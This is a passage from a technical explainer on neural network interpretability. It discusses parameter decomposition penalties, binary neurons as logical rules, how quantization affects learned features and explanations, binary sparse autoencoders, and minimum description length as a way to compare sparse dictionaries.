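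Gibson built the design by hand, and a trained network is unlikely to be so orderly. But Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in some of their decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the reading along the input direction was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

They responded with the penalty on frequent importance. If a subcomponent is fully important at N positions in a batch, it adds N to the total importance, and the new penalty is proportional to

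N log₂(1 + N)

Suppose that a subcomponent combines eight circuits, each of which the network uses at 100 positions. The circuits contribute 800 to the total importance whether or not VPD separates them. The new penalty is 800 × log₂ 801, or about 7,700, for the combined subcomponent and 8 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 5,300, for eight separate ones, so separating the circuits now lowers the penalty by almost a third.

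The same calculation would reward splitting one real mechanism into eight, each for a different set of inputs. The ablations are meant to prevent this, since the pieces would interfere with each other whenever the adversary left the wrong ones on. There is some evidence that they do. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (counting those active at least once in a million tokens; the figure of 9,972 uses a different definition). Transcoders, by contrast, used almost all the extra latents when given larger dictionaries.

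Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error and don't claim that it is the best choice, but they do give an argument for the logarithm. A small rounding error in a subcomponent's numbers does harm wherever the subcomponent is important, so a subcomponent that matters at more positions needs more bits per number to keep the total harm below a fixed limit. The number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the number of positions.

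## How many bits each number takes

A weight of 1 is easier to reason about than a weight of 1.15, and a neuron that is either on or off is easier to describe than one with thousands of possible strengths. A network that uses fewer bits per number might therefore be easier to understand. Researchers reduce bit-width by rounding the weights of a trained network, by training a network whose weights can take only a few values, or by restricting activations or latents to a few values. Rounding is a standard way to save memory, but the best argument for bit-width as a criterion comes from networks whose activations can take only two values.

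### A neuron as a logical rule

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron with three inputs, A, B and C, each of which is either 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 1 if

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

and 0 otherwise. There are only eight possible inputs, so we can compare it on all of them with a neuron that has simpler weights and outputs 1 if A + B − C ≥ 1.

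| A | B | C | 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C | At least 0.52? | A + B − C | At least 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | no | −1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | no | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | no | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | yes | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | yes | 1 | yes |

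The simpler neuron's condition is the same as A + B + (1 − C) ≥ 2, so it outputs 1 when at least two of these are true: A is on, B is on, C is off. Because the two neurons always agree, this also completely explains the original neuron.

The explanation works only because each input has two possible values. If A could be 0.5 while B and C were 0, the original neuron would output 1 (its total is 0.575) and the simpler one would output 0. Rounding every number to the nearest integer works here because the threshold, 0.52, rounds up to 1. If the threshold were 0.48, the original neuron would still give the same output for all eight input combinations, but the threshold would round down to 0, and the rounded neuron would be wrong on three of them.

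### How large the rule can get

A table is no use for a neuron with 100 inputs, which have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Shi and colleagues use an ordered binary decision diagram instead. This is a flowchart that asks about one input at a time, always in the same order, and merges any branches that lead to the same remaining questions. For the three-input neuron, the answers about A and B leave four cases:

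```
A on,  B on     output 1, whatever C is
A on,  B off    output 1 only if C is off
A off, B on     output 1 only if C is off
A off, B off    output 0, whatever C is
```

The two middle cases merge, so the diagram has four questions: one about A, two about B (one for each answer about A) and one about C.

Shi and colleagues give two upper bounds on the number of questions in such a diagram for a neuron with n inputs. With arbitrary real weights, the bound is O(2^(n/2)), which means that the number grows at most in proportion to 2^(n/2). If the weights and the threshold are integers, the bound is O(nW), where W is the sum of their absolute values.

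The second bound holds because the known inputs affect the output only through the remaining threshold, which is the amount the other inputs must still contribute. With integer weights, the remaining threshold is also an integer and can take only about 2W values, so the diagram needs at most about 2W nodes for each of the n inputs. With real weights, almost every combination of known inputs can leave a different remaining threshold, so far fewer branches may merge.

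If a neuron has 100 inputs and its weights are 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, their absolute values add up to at most 12,700. The threshold can't usefully be further from zero than that, since the neuron would then always give the same output, so W is at most 25,400. If the same neuron has ternary weights (−1, 0 or 1), W is at most 200.

| Weights | Largest W | Bound for 100 inputs, without constant factors |
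|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | no limit | about 1,100 trillion |
| 8-bit integers | 25,400 | 2.54 million |
| Ternary | 200 | 20,000 |

However, these are worst cases, and a neuron with precise weights can be as simple as one with coarse weights. Multiplying the first neuron's numbers by 100 gives 115A + 95B − 105C ≥ 52, for which W is 367 and nW is 1,101. For A + B − C ≥ 1, W is 4 and nW is 12, but both neurons have the same diagram with four questions.

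Shi and colleagues also measured the effect of precision on a single neuron with 256 inputs, which they trained to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 in a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. Increasing the precision of the weights from one decimal digit to two raised its accuracy only from about 97.8% to about 98.6%. The diagram of the neuron's exact behaviour grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits the computer ran out of memory in all ten attempts.

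A diagram within these bounds can still be hard to read. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all with weight 1, and outputs 1 when at least 50 of them are on. That rule explains the neuron completely, but its diagram has 2,550 questions, because at each input it needs a separate question for every running count that leaves the output undecided. Someone who saw only the diagram might take a long time to realise that the neuron counts how many inputs are on.

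### From one neuron to a network

If every neuron in a network is either on or off, each can be described by its own diagram, and connecting the diagrams describes the whole network. This description may still be intractable, meaning that even basic questions about it can take too long to answer in practice.

Suppose one hidden neuron is on only when input A is on, another is on only when A is off, and the output neuron is on only when both hidden neurons are on. Each hidden neuron can be on, but the output neuron never can. Neither hidden neuron's diagram shows this on its own, because the conflict comes from both neurons depending on A. To find such conflicts in general, a program has to combine the diagrams into one. Combining diagrams of sizes s and t takes up to about s × t steps, so combining ten diagrams with 100 questions each could produce one with up to 100¹⁰ questions.

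Shi and colleagues combined all the neurons of a small image classifier into a single diagram. The classifier has two layers of filters and one output neuron, and it told 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy. The diagram, a more compact relative of the decision diagram, had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. Nobody is likely to read a diagram of that size, but a program can search it for exact answers about the classifier.

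For one image of a 0, the program found three white pixels that make the network output "0" as long as they stay white, whatever the other 253 pixels are. The researchers then filled in the other pixels to make the picture look like a 1, and the network still output "0". They concluded that the network had learned which pixels best separate the two digits in its training images, rather than what makes a digit a 0 or a 1.

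This is a strong form of prediction, since it covers every possible image. But the diagram shows only which output goes with each input. Two networks that compute the same function by different steps could have the same diagram, so a reader can't use it to find out what the hidden neurons do.

The number of bits also doesn't determine the size of the diagram. Shi and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture to tell 1s from 2s, starting from different random numbers. One reached 98.18% accuracy and had a diagram with 1,298 nodes, while the other reached 96.93% and had a diagram with 203. The network with the smaller diagram was also easier to fool. Over all possible images, changing its answer took an average of 3.62 pixel flips, compared with 11.77 for the other.

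A network that uses few bits per number can also be hard to verify. Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given answer stays the same under every change to fewer than k inputs is coNP-complete. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but no known efficient method always finds one or rules it out. Their proof uses logical formulas, and on-off neurons with weights of −1, 0 and 1 can act as the parts of such a formula, so the difficulty extends to ternary networks. Computing the average number of flips over all inputs seems harder still, because it requires counting inputs instead of finding one. Once a decision diagram is built, a program can answer the question about a single input in time proportional to the diagram's size, but building the diagram may be the hard part.

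### Rounding a trained network

Neurons in language models can usually take many values, not just on or off. When engineers quantize a model, they often round its weights but not its activations, so its neurons do not become logical rules.

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, rounds each weight to the closest of a set of evenly spaced values. This turns some of the smallest weights into zeros, but a reader still has most of the connections to trace.

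Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared five language models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. They tested the models on five tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions and recognising toxic comments. Accuracy usually fell by 1–4% at lower precision, but the 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B lost 14% on toxic comments, and the 8-bit version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 17% on film reviews.

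They also counted dead, salient and redundant neurons in the first, middle and last layers. A neuron was dead if its activation stayed close to zero on the whole dataset, and salient if its estimated contribution to an answer was more than 80% of the largest in its layer. Two neurons were redundant if the correlation between their activations was above 0.8. If rounding simplified a network, we might expect more dead neurons or fewer salient ones.

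| Measure | Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead neurons, first layer | Phi-2 | 21.51% | 21.52% | 21.46% |
| Salient neurons | Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Salient neurons | Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |
| Redundant pairs | Phi-2 | 907,352 | 748,867 | 781,583 |
| Redundant pairs | Llama-2-7B | 21,644 | 24,124 | 23,315 |

The number of dead neurons hardly changed, and the other counts rose in some models and fell in others. Singh and Sajjad saw no change drastic enough to discourage people from using quantized models. Their results also give no reason to think quantized models are easier to understand. Because they compared totals, they could have missed changes in which neurons are salient or what those neurons respond to.

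### Whether the same features remain

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) compared individual features before and after rounding in two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using an existing SAE for each. Duan ran the original and the rounded model on the same text, passed both sets of activations through the same SAE, and calculated the correlation between each latent's activity in the two models. A latent "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was from 0.5 to 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

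Duan also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between, so lower is better. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
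| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, but almost a fifth of its latents no longer closely matched the original's. At 6 bits, perplexity was only 4% worse, but about half of the latents fell below the cutoff. Someone who chose a bit-width by perplexity alone would not have known that descriptions of the original model's latents might no longer apply.

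The perplexity figures call for caution, because the original model's perplexity was 459, very high for a modern language model. Duan's method raises perplexity by splitting the text into short blocks, since the model loses its context at the start of each one. A second method that kept more context gave a perplexity of 46, and by that measure the 6-bit model was 3.5% better than the original. When a model's predictions are this poor to begin with, a small improvement after rounding is weak evidence of how well it works.

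The survival rates also depend on the cutoff. For Pythia-70M at 6 bits, 62% of latents survived with a cutoff of 0.9, but 80% would have survived with 0.8 and 44% with 0.95. A latent with a correlation of 0.85 misses the 0.9 cutoff but may well keep the same description. Duan didn't test whether the changes alter the effect of intervening on a latent. The study also used only the simplest rounding method, so the methods engineers use in practice may do less harm. A new SAE trained on the rounded model might also recover features that the old one misses.

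Whether a latent survived depended mostly on how strongly it could activate. At 6 bits in Gemma-2-2B, 92% of latents in the quarter with the highest peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the quarter with the lowest. Rounding seems to add a little noise everywhere, which drowns out weak signals. Duan also removed the smallest 16% of Gemma's weights, which raised perplexity by a similar amount and harmed mostly the same latents (the two rankings of latents by damage had a correlation of 0.98).

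### Explanations of rounded image classifiers

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, asked whether rounding changes which parts of an image a classifier seems to rely on. They rounded the weights of five classifiers to 8 and 4 bits and tested them on two tasks, including telling pizza from steak. For each image they made heatmaps with two common methods. Grad-CAM uses the network's last filter layer to highlight regions that raise the score of an answer. LIME changes parts of the image many times, records the output each time, and fits a simple model to the results.

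The table gives the average correlation between the original network's heatmaps and the rounded network's.

| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

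The architecture affected the heatmaps more than the number of bits did. DenseNet161 at 4 bits had almost the same heatmaps as the original, while EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits had very different ones. Rabbi and colleagues say that accuracy fell only slightly, so it would not have revealed the difference. On one photograph, EfficientNet-B0's confidence in its answer fell from 0.92 to 0.54 at 8 bits. With two possible answers, 0.54 is close to chance, but a correct answer adds the same amount to accuracy at either confidence.

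They then tested whether the heatmaps identified regions that mattered. They removed the highlighted regions step by step and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell, then revealed the same regions in a blurred image and recorded how fast it rose. The difference between the average confidence in the two tests is larger for a better heatmap. For EfficientNet-B0 with LIME, it was 0.16 for the original network and 0.14 at 4 bits, although the two versions' heatmaps were nearly unrelated. The difference also changed little for most of the other networks, though for VGG19 with LIME it fell from 0.43 to 0.34.

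The rounded network may rely on different regions, and its new heatmap may describe them about as well as the old heatmap described the original network's. But LIME makes its changes at random, so two runs on the same network can also disagree. The low LIME correlations are hard to interpret without knowing how much such runs differ. Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem, and its correlations fell less.

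A high correlation between heatmaps before and after rounding can also mislead. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier trained to account for 8-bit rounding. Its built-in heatmaps barely changed after rounding, with an average rank correlation of 0.994 over 3,600 maps. But *qZACH-ViT* also warns that smooth heatmaps can stay similar even after the network is randomised, so a heatmap that barely changes after rounding may have little to do with what the network learned.

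There is less evidence about how rounding affects the explanations that language models give for their own answers. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) suggests that rounding may harm the wording of these explanations more than their faithfulness, because many different sets of weights can lead to the same decisions. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

If people use the rounded version of a model, researchers should therefore study that version, or at least check that their explanations still apply to it. None of these studies found that rounding made a network easier to explain.

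### Training with few weight values

Rounding a network's weights after training can damage it because it learned with more precise weights. A network trained with coarse weights from the start can adapt to them. Similarly, networks trained with few connections had simpler circuits than networks pruned afterwards. BitNet is a language model design in which most weights can take only two or three values, depending on the version.

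In an informal experiment, a researcher repeated the superposition tests of Elhage and colleagues with BitNet-style layers. The main test compared ordinary and low-bit networks with 5 neurons, which had to store 20 features, at several levels of sparsity. Features had to be slightly rarer before the low-bit networks started to use superposition. When each feature was present on 3% of inputs, the low-bit network stored about as many features as the ordinary one but with less overlap, and it arranged the overlapping features in opposite pairs. At most other levels, the two kinds of network behaved similarly. Both also arranged correlated features in similar ways.

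The researcher thought low-bit networks might have a slight advantage at some levels of sparsity, but warned that far too little work had been done to draw strong conclusions. The differences were small and appeared in a narrow range, and the experiment measured only how features overlap, not whether anyone understood the networks better.

It isn't obvious which way the effect should go. A reader who replied to the experiment pointed out that fewer bits might force a network to pack its features more tightly, but that coarse weights also leave fewer distinct directions to pack them into. For example, in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each feature overlaps its neighbours by about 0.31, measured as the cosine of the angle between their directions. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, two neurons allow only eight directions, 45 degrees apart. If five features each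 take a different direction, at least two must be next to each other and overlap by 0.71, so the network may do better to drop a feature.

This limit soon stops mattering as networks grow. Thirty neurons already allow more than 200 trillion ternary combinations, which leaves plenty of room for superposition. Each weight would be simple to read, but a reader would still have to work out which mixtures of neurons stand for which features.

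### Latents that are on or off

The third approach restricts the latents of a sparse dictionary. A latent in an ordinary SAE can have any positive strength, and its description often fits only when it is strongly active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent from a small language model that was active inside the documentation of Python code in the top 70% of its range, but in many other kinds of text at lower strengths. The exact strengths of a dictionary's latents might also contain information that nobody can interpret.

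Quirke and colleagues removed this possibility by making every latent binary. After the TopK step, they replaced each positive value with 1, so an active latent always adds the same vector. This makes quantities harder to represent. An ordinary latent can represent any strength from 0 to 3, but a binary one can only be absent or present. Two binary latents along the same direction, one adding 1 and the other adding 2, can represent the whole numbers from 0 to 3 but nothing in between, and representing 3 takes two active latents instead of one.

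They tested the idea on SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, mainly using transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. Binary latents scored as well as ordinary ones or better on automated interpretability, in every layer and at every number of active latents they tested. However, the binary transcoders had higher reconstruction error, and substituting them into the model harmed its predictions more.

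The advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it was active. The binary transcoders had some latents that were active extremely often and had no clear meaning. In one layer, the most frequent latent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%.

For example, suppose 999 latents each score 0.9 and are active on one token in a thousand, while one more latent scores 0.5 and is active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.90, but the average weighted by activity is only 0.77, because the frequent latent accounts for a third of all activity. The weighted figure is closer to what someone reading through a text would experience, because they would meet the unclear latent on half of the tokens.

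Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once stored in low strengths had moved into these frequent latents. If so, making each latent simpler moves the part that people can't interpret somewhere else, and that part may be impossible to remove entirely. They haven't proved this, since they didn't trace what information the frequent latents carry. On a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, however, binary latents still scored higher after weighting, 0.80 against 0.66, although this result came from a single training run. Quirke and colleagues still do not recommend binary latents for most purposes.

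Their scores also missed some errors. One binary latent got a perfect score for a description about the verb "search", even though it was inactive on several uses of the word in the same passages where it was active on others. The test had compared its active examples with random text, not with other passages about searching. Removing most groups of latents from the model did about the same harm whatever their scores, but removing two groups with very high scores did more. Latents that nobody can describe can therefore matter as much to the model as most of those with good descriptions.

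In a different test, Quirke and colleagues used a few latents at a time to classify text by concept, after some extra training of both kinds of transcoder. The binary version was more accurate in three of the four layers, with 77.3% against 74.5% in one of them. Some concepts are yes-or-no while others come in degrees, and the researchers suggest that future dictionaries could contain both kinds of latent.

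### Discouraging frequent latents

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also use binary latents but train them differently. They don't fix how many can be active on an input. Instead, they add a penalty based on x, the share of a batch of inputs on which a latent is active:

penalty = −x log₂ x

A latent active on 1% of the batch adds about 0.07 to the first penalty, and one active on half of it adds 0.5. A second penalty discourages latents from being active together. In tests on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, most of the binary latents were rarely active, while some latents in the ordinary SAEs were active very often. Binary values therefore don't have to produce the frequent latents that Quirke and colleagues found.

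Whether the latents became easier to understand depends on the measure. Cho and colleagues asked a language model what the tokens that most strongly involved a latent had in common, then scored the latent by how many new examples fitted the answer. A score above zero requires only that some examples fit. They compared their method with five others at five places in the models. Their method produced the most latents with scores above zero at four of the five places, but its average score was lower than that of a TopK SAE at all five. In layer 11 of the smaller model, for instance, 3,882 of their method's 5,464 latents in use scored above zero, compared with 2,540 of 3,417 for the TopK SAE, but the average score over all latents in use was 0.36 for their method and 0.44 for the TopK SAE.

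Cho and colleagues attribute the lower average to complex features that are hard to put into words, and report that their method has the higher average if they remove some of the low-scoring latents. But removing low scores would raise any method's average. Their method's reconstruction error was also higher than the TopK SAE's in all five places, though often only slightly.

They also varied the number of bits directly. Instead of letting each binary value add its own vector, they combined several of them into one latent with more possible strengths, so two bits gave four strengths and four bits gave sixteen. These are the results for layer 11:

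| Bits per latent | Reconstruction error | Latents in use | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

The one-bit latents had the lowest average score and the highest error, and there were almost twice as many of them as four-bit latents. Cho and colleagues think a binary dictionary splits a continuous property, such as the amount of red in a colour, into several latents. A reader of the one-bit dictionary doesn't need to know how strongly a latent is active, but has about 2,600 more descriptions to learn.

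## Description length as a common unit

Cho and colleagues' one-bit dictionary has simpler latents than the four-bit version, but almost twice as many. To decide whether that is a good trade, we need a unit that accounts for both the complexity of each latent and the number of latents. The usual candidate is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed, uses description length to choose between theories. According to *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, the best theory of some data minimises the length of the theory plus the length of the data when encoded with the theory's help. The second length grows with every mistake the theory makes, because the code has to correct it.

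Suppose a neuron is either on or off at each of 10,000 tokens, and we want to tell someone who already has the text which tokens it is on for. Sending one bit per token takes 10,000 bits. We could instead send a written description of when the neuron is on, at 8 bits per character, and a list of the tokens the description gets wrong. The error counts in this example are invented.

| Description | Bits for the description | Tokens it gets wrong | Bits for corrections | Total |
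|---|---|---|---|---|
| "active on digits" | 128 | 50 | 450 | 578 |
| "active on digits except in dates" | 256 | 20 | 205 | 461 |
| A 60-character description with no errors | 480 | 0 | 0 | 480 |

The second description is best by this measure, although it is neither the shortest nor the most accurate. The calculation assumes that the other person knows English, including what counts as a date.

### The measures in bits

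The same approach puts weight sparsity, rank and bit-width on one scale. The table below gives description lengths for 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, at 16 bits per number except in the table's last row.

| Matrix | What the code contains | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000,000 numbers | 16,000,000 |
| 1 entry in 1,000 nonzero | 1,000 positions and 1,000 numbers | about 27,400 |
| Rank 1 | Two vectors of 1,000 numbers | 32,000 |
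| One bit per entry | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 |

The rank-1 figure uses the same count of numbers that Braun and colleagues used to justify summed rank. For the sparse matrix, the 1,000 values take 16,000 bits. The remaining bits, about 11,400, specify the positions of those values. This is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 1,000 positions out of a million.

A simpler code would list the row and column of each nonzero entry, using about 20 bits for each position. The sparse matrix would then take about 36,000 bits, more than the rank-1 matrix. Even in this example, which matrix counts as simpler depends on how we encode the positions.

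The common unit also lets us compare amounts of sparsity, rank and bit-width. A million bits can describe a full-rank matrix with one bit per entry, a matrix of rank 31, or a matrix with about 46,000 nonzero entries. But equal description length is no reason to expect that a person would find the three equally easy to follow.

### Naming the active latents

For a sparse dictionary with C latents, of which k are active on a token, the code has to say which latents are active and how strongly. If each strength takes b bits, the cost per token is

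bits = log₂(C choose k) + kb

where "C choose k" is the number of ways to pick k latents out of C. Two dictionaries with 8-bit strengths compare as follows.

| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents | Bits for names | Bits for strengths | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 32 | 330 | 256 | 586 |
| 1,048,576 | 16 | 276 | 128 | 404 |

The second dictionary is 64 times larger, yet its code is almost a third shorter. Each name takes more bits, but there are half as many names and strengths to send.

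These totals leave out the dictionary. If each latent's direction consists of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, and each number takes 8 bits, the smaller dictionary takes about 101 million bits and the larger one 6.4 billion. The larger dictionary saves about 182 bits per token, so it takes about 35 million tokens to offset its extra size. A person might need only a 60-character description of each latent instead of its direction, but it would still take about 2.7 million tokens to offset the extra descriptions. The larger dictionary is therefore a bad choice for someone who plans to study a few hundred passages, although it is a good one for compressing a large collection of text.

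Training can include a penalty for each dictionary entry. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalises the reconstruction error, the activation strengths and the greatest strength at which each entry is used. It interprets these penalties as the lengths of the corrections, the codes for individual inputs and the dictionary, respectively, although none of them counts bits.

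### Choosing an autoencoder by its length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied this approach to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, who receives the SAE's decoder once and, for each token, a list of the active latents and their strengths. The friend uses these to rebuild the activations to within an agreed error.

L0 does not charge for extra latents, so minimising it alone favours ever wider dictionaries, up to one with a separate latent for every activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead use an approximate upper limit on the number of bits per token:

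bits = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here B is the number of bits per strength and D is the size of the dictionary. Widening the dictionary makes every name longer, so a lower L0 is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than the longer names add.

They applied the formula to an SAE for GPT-2 small with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents. At 7 bits per strength, it needs 1,405 bits per token, or about 1,100 if the code leaves out the order in which the latents are listed, which carries no information. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. For the sparse extreme, they considered a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and reported 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006, and they seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits for the strength instead of adding them. With this correction, the SAE's code is still the shortest, but by a much smaller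 margin. They acknowledge that the comparison also favours the SAE, because it recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

The sparse extreme gives an even shorter description if its dictionary only has to cover a particular dataset. With a billion tokens, identifying the right latent takes 30 bits, compared with the SAE's 1,405. But the dictionary would have to contain a billion activations of 5,376 bits each, so sending it would take as many bits as sending the activations directly. The MDL principle therefore excludes this lookup table only if we count the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length, but then neglect it because the number of decoder bits per token shrinks as the dataset grows. For the lookup table, that number doesn't shrink, because the dictionary grows with the dataset.

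To choose an SAE in practice, they do the following:

1. They set a limit on the reconstruction error.
2. They train SAEs of different widths and L0 values that stay within the limit.
3. They round the strengths as coarsely as the limit allows.
4. They calculate the average number of bits per input from how often each latent takes each rounded value.
5. They pick the SAE with the fewest bits.

The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits. SAEs with few latents and a high L0 learned small fragments and points. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 learned whole digits that resembled images from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits. Strokes seem the most useful parts for explaining a digit, but this judgement rests on the researchers' inspection of the latents. It is much harder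 to say what the equivalent of a stroke would be in a language model.

### Latents that make sense separately

A short code may be unreadable, as a compressed file is when opened in a text editor. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity: the explanation of several latents together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. For example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" combine into a description of one object. Without this property, a reader might have to study combinations of latents, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs.

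They point out that an SAE with a linear decoder meets the requirement automatically, since each latent adds its own vector to the output. This guarantees that the latents' contributions to the activations add up, but their effects on the rest of the network may not. For example, if a later neuron switches on only when its input exceeds 1, two latents that each contribute 0.6 to that input will switch it on together but not separately.

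Independent additivity also lets the sender encode each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two yes-or-no features, A and B. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. Another has three latents, only one of which can be active at a time: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both. The table gives the results when each feature is present on 10% of inputs.

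| Inputs with both features | Dictionary | L0 | Bits, latents coded separately | Bits, latents coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as expected by chance | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 1%, as expected by chance | Three latents | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 |
| 8% | Three latents | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0. With separate codes, it also has the shorter description when the features usually occur together, but not when they are independent. Description length therefore discourages splitting when the extra latent is least useful. But a joint code for all the latents has the same length for both dictionaries (last column), because they carry the same information. The difference in description length comes entirely from encoding the latents separately.

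A different code can also help with absorption, where a specific latent replaces a general one that should be active too. In an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, half of all inputs are animals and half of those are birds. An SAE with latents for "bird" and "other animal" has an L0 of 0.5 and needs 1.62 bits per input. A hierarchical code first encodes whether the input is an animal and, only if it is, whether it is a bird. This takes 1.5 bits, although L0 rises to 0.75 because both latents are active on birds. The more faithful pair of latents therefore has the shorter description if the code uses the hierarchy.

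*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to concepts that need several directions. It grouped latents into blocks that switch on together, while the values within each block can vary. If the 16,384 latents in the earlier example formed blocks of four, the 32 active latents would make up 8 active blocks out of 4,096. Identifying the active blocks would take 81 bits, compared with 330 for identifying the latents individually, and the total description length would fall from 586 bits to 337. The saving disappears if most of the four numbers in a block are unnecessary, so description length can help to choose the block size, whereas reconstruction error alone favours larger blocks.

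On DINOv3, a vision model, all three block methods described activations more compactly than ordinary SAEs, and the concepts the blocks found typically had two to four dimensions. In artificial data with known curved shapes, the blocks recovered 93–97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for the single latents of a TopK SAE. These results are some of the best evidence for using description length as a criterion, because the shorter code also matched the known structure better.

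However, the shortest code can also have less readable latents. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, studied artificial data in which each activation is a sum of perpendicular concept vectors. They measured length by L0, left out the cost of the dictionary, and counted a latent as polysemantic to the extent that its direction differs from the closest single concept. If every latent has to match one concept, then under their simplifying assumptions

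L0 + reconstruction error = average number of concepts present

In the example where A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, each input contains 0.2 concepts on average. An SAE with one latent per concept therefore needs an L0 of 0.2 to reconstruct everything, while the three-latent SAE needs only 0.12. Its third latent points halfway between A and B, so it counts as a mixture. The more often concepts occur together, the more mixing them can lower L0.

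Whether "A and B together" is a mixture or a legitimate concept depends on how the network uses it. "Hot dog", for example, deserves its own latent. Mencattini and colleagues can call the third latent a mixture because they generated the data. For language models, they derived conditions that any measure of mixing should satisfy, and tested existing measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None of the widely used measures clearly passed. Automated interpretability scores did worse than much simpler measures, so they are a poor way to check whether shorter codes have clearer latents.

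### A short description of what?

Bushnaq and colleagues agree that interpretability calls for short descriptions, but they ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the series of nonlinear steps that turns an input into an output. An SAE gives a short description of a network's activations on an input, and their own method, VPD, gives one of the weights that matter on that input.

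The three can differ greatly. A list of active latents describes an intermediate result but not how the network computed it. A short list of weights can specify a long computation if the network uses each weight many times, as the pruned convolutional network did.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the description length of the active weights "merely a proxy measure" for the description length of the computation. They also regard their limit on rank and their penalty on subcomponents that are frequently important as proxies. They consider it an open problem to find a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

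Their circuit diagrams also leave out part of the computation. An attribution graph records how strongly each part of the network influenced each later part on a given input, but it does not include the functions that connect them, so nobody can calculate the network's output from the graph alone. For example, if two parts both strongly influence a third, the third might add their values, multiply them or respond only when both are large. A graph can therefore be short because it omits information that a full explanation would need.

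The length of a good description of the computation depends on how much error a reader will accept. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training a function that predicts, on a sliding scale, how much each subcomponent matters. The same decomposition could then provide a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one.

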